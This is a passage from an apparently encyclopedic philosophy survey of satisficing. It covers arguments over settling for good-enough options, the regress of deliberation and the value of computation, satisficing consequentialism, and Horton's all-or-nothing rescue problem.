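Tucker has answered the main objections to static satisficing, but he thinks there are no good arguments for it either, and he describes the result as a stalemate. The existing arguments support declining the best option only when some other consideration, such as a promise or somebody's rights, counts against it.

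### What the seller wants

In *Satisficing and optimality* (1998), Michael Byron objected that satisficers choose poor means to their own ends. If Moe's ultimate aim is to get as much money as he can, accepting the fourth offer prevents him from achieving it. Tucker agrees, but points out that a satisficer need not have that aim. Moe's ultimate aim might be to get at least $15,000, and the fourth offer fully achieves that.

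But then it is unclear that the fifth offer is better for Moe. Armstrong's critics made a similar point about his satisficer. If "better" means closer to what Moe wants, the two offers are equally good, and he hasn't declined a better one. He has declined a better one if the word means better for him whether or not he wants it. But he has still chosen well given what he wants, so the complaint must be that he wants too little.

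Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the options are ranked by what a person wants or by what would benefit them. The difference is hard to see in examples about money, because most people both want more money and would benefit from it.

Schmidtz defends settling for less by distinguishing local from global goals. Selling the house is a local goal, while having a good life is a global one, and a seller can't spend the same time on both the sale and the rest of his life. It can therefore be rational for him to accept a price that would be too low if only the sale mattered. This argument justifies most real sellers who stop early, but not Moe, because waiting for the fifth offer takes no time.

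Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan suggested in 1986 that people might do best overall by developing a habit of aiming at the good enough for its own sake. Such a habit might serve Moe well in ordinary sales, where comparing offers takes time, and could be worth keeping even though it loses him $3,456 in this very unusual sale. Tucker doesn't count this as satisficing in the strict sense, because the habit serves the larger aim of doing as well as possible.

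Satisficing is easier to defend when there is no best option. Suppose the offers kept rising by 20 percent forever and still took no time. For every offer Moe could accept, there would be a better one, so the argument against the fourth offer would count against all of them. Roy Sorensen accepted that any choice in such a case is irrational. Many other philosophers think Moe could rationally accept some very high offer. Their view is more plausible, because refusing every offer would leave him with nothing. But this doesn't justify satisficing when Moe has only five offers, since one of them is the best.

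### Whether sensible satisficing is really maximising

If satisficing makes sense only when it saves time, effort or other resources, perhaps every sensible satisficer is a maximiser who takes those savings into account. Jan Narveson called this "maxificing". *We Are Optimizers* defends a similar view by reinterpreting its opponents' examples.

Patricia Greenspan gave an example from her own life. She was enjoying a holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier there but was content to stay. In the paper's numerical version, a day in Rome is worth 12 units and a day on the Riviera 10. She has seven days left, the journey takes one of them, and the trouble of travelling takes away 2 units. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units. Staying is also worth 7 × 10 = 70, so it is an optimal choice.

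But the result depends on the numbers. If the trouble of travelling reduced Rome's value by only 1 unit, Rome would be worth 71 and Greenspan would be giving up a better option. Since nobody measured her trouble, the calculation shows only that she might have been optimising. Schmidtz complains that such reinterpretations credit people with calculations they often don't make. *We Are Optimizers* replies that people often do calculate, though its opponents deny it, and gives the example of bargain hunters who enjoy comparing prices.

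Experiments can sometimes show whether a dislike of further draws explains why people settle for less. Casner's students, for example, set their thresholds too low for any plausible dislike to explain. So the view doesn't fully describe what people who settle for less are doing, although it may still be the right standard for judging them.

The standard has to be definite, though. In an example from Edmund Henden, a traveller expects between 4 and 6 units of enjoyment from Paris, which he knows, and between 2 and 9 from each of Dubai, Barcelona and Johannesburg. He is sure that one of the three is better than Paris but doesn't know which, so he goes to Paris. Henden considers this genuine satisficing, but *We Are Optimizers* classifies it as optimising because Paris has the best worst case. Going to Dubai could also count as optimising, because no option has a better best case. If an observer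 can pick the rule after seeing the choice, the claim that people optimise rules out very little.

Barry Schwartz and two colleagues recommend that people who can't assign probabilities choose the option that would remain satisfactory in the widest range of circumstances. For example, a student who wants to study biology should prefer a university with three suitable biologists to one with a single biologist who might leave. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich showed that this rule is a form of optimising against the worst case. The student settles for a good enough education but maximises the range of circumstances in which it would remain good enough.

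### The regress of deliberation

An agent that counts the time and effort of searching when it maximises also has to work out the best time to stop, which itself takes time. It then has to work out how much time to spend on that, which takes more time, and so on without end. Schmidtz used this regress to argue against the idea that people must always optimise. Alex Michalos gave a version about options, in which the best choice has to come from the best set of options, and choosing that set is another decision.

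The problem arises in the earlier example, where each look deducts 2 points. A rough threshold of 60 nets 75 points on average, and the best threshold, 80, nets 80. Suppose the effort of calculating the best threshold deducts another 6 points. The agent should then use the rough threshold, because calculating the best one would leave it with 74. But to know this, the agent has to know how much it would gain from the calculation, and finding that out may take most of the same effort.

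*We Are Optimizers* replies that satisficers face the same regress, since a satisfactory option has to come from a satisfactory set of options, and somebody has to decide which sets are satisfactory. It adds that people usually end the regress without deliberating. Someone dressing for a party, for example, considers only the shoes they own and never asks whether to consider others. Most deliberation surely ends this way, but that doesn't show that it ends at a good point.

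The paper also argues that when a decision could always be improved, every stopping point is as good as any other, so stopping anywhere is optimal. This doesn't follow, because some stopping points can be better than others even if none is best. In the endless series of rising offers, the tenth is more than five times the first, so stopping at the first is clearly worse than stopping at the tenth.

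Its more modest conclusion is that an agent optimises, in the only sense possible for human beings, if it takes the best of the options it considers. The agent can still settle for limits that are only good enough when deciding which options to consider and how long to think. Most satisficers could accept this. Those limits may affect the result more than the final choice does, so an agent that sets them by asking only what is good enough is an optimiser in a fairly weak sense.

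### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good held that a rational agent should take into account the time and effort of thinking, and he called this type II rationality. By this standard, the agent in the threshold example should use the rough threshold. It could even be rational in Good's sense without having considered the question, if its habit happened to be a good one. But Good's standard only defines the right amount of thinking, and an agent that tried to calculate that amount would face the same regress again.

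In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, one can represent the whole regress of decisions about decisions as a single problem whose options already include the ways of deciding. An agent that solved this problem would have no further question about how to decide. The idea of an optimal choice can therefore be coherent despite the regress. But a solution can exist even if a limited agent has no way to find it, and the single problem may be much harder than the original one.

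Computer scientists have a more practical approach, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around the same time. They treat each step of thinking as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected value of the choice made after it − expected value of the choice the agent would make now − cost of the computation

Thinking, like taking another look, is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. Fisch and colleagues' program for choosing among language models follows the same principle.

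Programs often evaluate one step of thinking at a time, which can make them stop too soon. Suppose an agent has a policy it knows to be worth 60 and estimates another at 50. Each step of thinking lowers the final payoff by half a point and raises or lowers the estimate by 8, with equal probability. A single step can't raise the estimate above 58, so it can't change the choice, and an agent that looks only one step ahead stops immediately.

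An agent that looks two steps ahead sees that it should continue. If the first step raises the estimate to 58, the second has an even chance of raising it to 66, an improvement of 6. The second step is then worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. The first step has an even chance of leading to it, so the whole plan is worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.75 points.

Looking further ahead takes more computation, so someone has to decide how far is enough. Designers usually set the limit in advance, or let a program learn from many similar problems when more thinking tends to help. This stops the regress of thinking about how long to think after one or two levels, and the computation used to set the limit is shared across many decisions. It works less well for an agent facing an unfamiliar problem, because past problems may be a poor guide to how much thinking the new one needs.

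In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) pairs the regress with another puzzle, in which an agent deliberates rationally and as a result acts irrationally. Suppose someone sensibly saves effort by deciding to reject any job that offers less than 25 days' holiday. Following this rule, they reject a job with 24 days and twice the salary. One response is to weaken the standards for acting, so that this rejection counts as rational. Another is to judge an act only by the deliberation behind it, which also makes the rejection rational.

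Thorstad instead judges the adoption of a rule separately from the acts that follow from it. The job seeker can be rational in adopting the rule but irrational in turning down the job. Likewise, if Moe took the fourth offer out of a good habit, the habit can have been worth having even though $17,280 was a worse price than $20,736.

### Satisficing as a moral theory

Moe is the only one who loses when he declines the fifth offer, but settling for less is a different matter when other people bear the loss. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on the value of its outcome. In its usual form, the theory requires people to bring about the best outcome they can, which could mean giving away most of what they own. Satisficing consequentialism, which Slote proposed in 1984, requires only an outcome that is good enough, so it seems to demand much less.

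In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the theory and argued that each permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. Suppose an outcome worth 60 is good enough. If Ann does nothing, the outcome will be worth 90, but she presses a button that reduces it to 60. The theory permits this, although other people lose 30 points and she gains nothing.

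Requiring Ann to choose something better than doing nothing would rule out this case but not others. Suppose the outcome will be worth 40 if she does nothing. She can raise it to 90 by pulling one lever, or to 60 by pulling another that is just as easy to reach. If she chooses 60 to keep people from having more, her act is still good enough and better than doing nothing, but it is hard to believe that this makes it permissible.

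Tucker's distinction might also defend Ann's choice, since the 60 points might justify it and the other 30 might not require anything of her. But this defence is less convincing for Ann than for Moe. Someone who thinks that Moe may do as he likes with his own money can consistently think that Ann may not withhold a benefit from others when she could provide it without any sacrifice.

Some satisficers therefore allow people to do less than the best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that these attempts fail too. A simple rule of this kind is easy to refute, because it would excuse someone who made the whole sacrifice and then deliberately prevented some of the good it could have done.

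A more recent version of the theory limits how much effort morality can demand, and requires people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. Ann would then have to pull the lever that leads to 90. But a limit on effort might still leave morality too demanding, because some large sacrifices, such as signing away one's savings, take little effort.

### All or nothing

Joe Horton's all or nothing problem shows that the amount of good an act does doesn't always determine whether it is permissible. *All or nothing, but if not all, next best or nothing* describes his example, in which a building is about to crush two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child and lose her arms, or save both children and lose her arms.

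Losing both arms is such a great sacrifice that doing nothing seems permissible. Saving only one child seems wrong, because the rescuer could save the other without losing anything more. But if the only permissible choices are to save both or to save neither, then someone who isn't going to save both seemingly ought to save neither. That is hard to accept, since a child who could have lived would be left to die.

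Saving one child is better for the children than saving none, yet saving one seems wrong and saving none doesn't. No threshold for the number of lives saved can give this result, because a threshold low enough to permit saving none also permits saving one.

Including the passer-by's arms in the calculation doesn't solve the problem. Let V be any measure of how good each option is, and let t be the threshold for a permissible one. To permit doing nothing and forbid saving one child, the measure must satisfy

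V(save neither) ≥ t > V(save one)

A theory that accepts both of Horton's claims and uses a threshold on a single scale must rank saving neither child above saving one. For example, if saving each child counts for 10 points and losing your arms counts for 15 against, doing nothing is worth 0, saving one child is worth −5 and saving both is worth 5. A threshold of 0 then forbids saving only one child, but only because that option scores below saving nobody. A theory that accepts both claims but rejects this ranking has to use something other than such a threshold.

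Horton's own solution depends on what the passer-by is willing to do. If she is willing to give up her arms to save one child, she ought to save both. If she isn't going to save both, she ought to save one. Someone unwilling to lose her arms is still permitted to do nothing. This explains why saving one is wrong without implying that she ought to save nobody. But it places a stricter duty on someone willing to make the sacrifice than on someone who isn't, which some people may find unfair.

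*All or nothing, but if not all, next best or nothing* uses conditional permissions instead. Saving only one child is wrong, but *given* that the passer-by isn't going to save both, she may save one or neither. This removes the pressure to leave both children to die, and it doesn't make her duties depend on her willingness to lose her arms. It also permits her to save neither child even if she would have been willing to save one, whereas Horton's solution is stricter on that point.

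Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why it is wrong to save only one child by arguing that the passer-by's freedom to do nothing protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she has decided to give them up, that interest is no longer at stake, so she has no excuse for leaving the second child. On this account, someone who has already accepted the sacrifice should compare saving one child with saving both, which requires no further sacrifice, rather than with saving neither.

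The same comparison applies to less dramatic choices. Suppose a donor decides to give away $5,000 without being obliged to. With that money, one charity would cure one person of blindness and another would cure two. The donor seems to have a good reason to choose the second charity, even though giving to the first is better than giving nothing. A promise to the first charity or a close tie to the person it would cure might change this, and most philosophers accept countervailing considerations of this kind.

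The verdict also depends on the passer-by knowing that she can save both children. Suppose she has found one child in the building and doesn't know whether there is another. If she keeps searching, the roof may fall on the child she has found. Carrying that child out at once would be dynamic satisficing, and few people would call it wrong, even if it later turned out that she had time to save a second.
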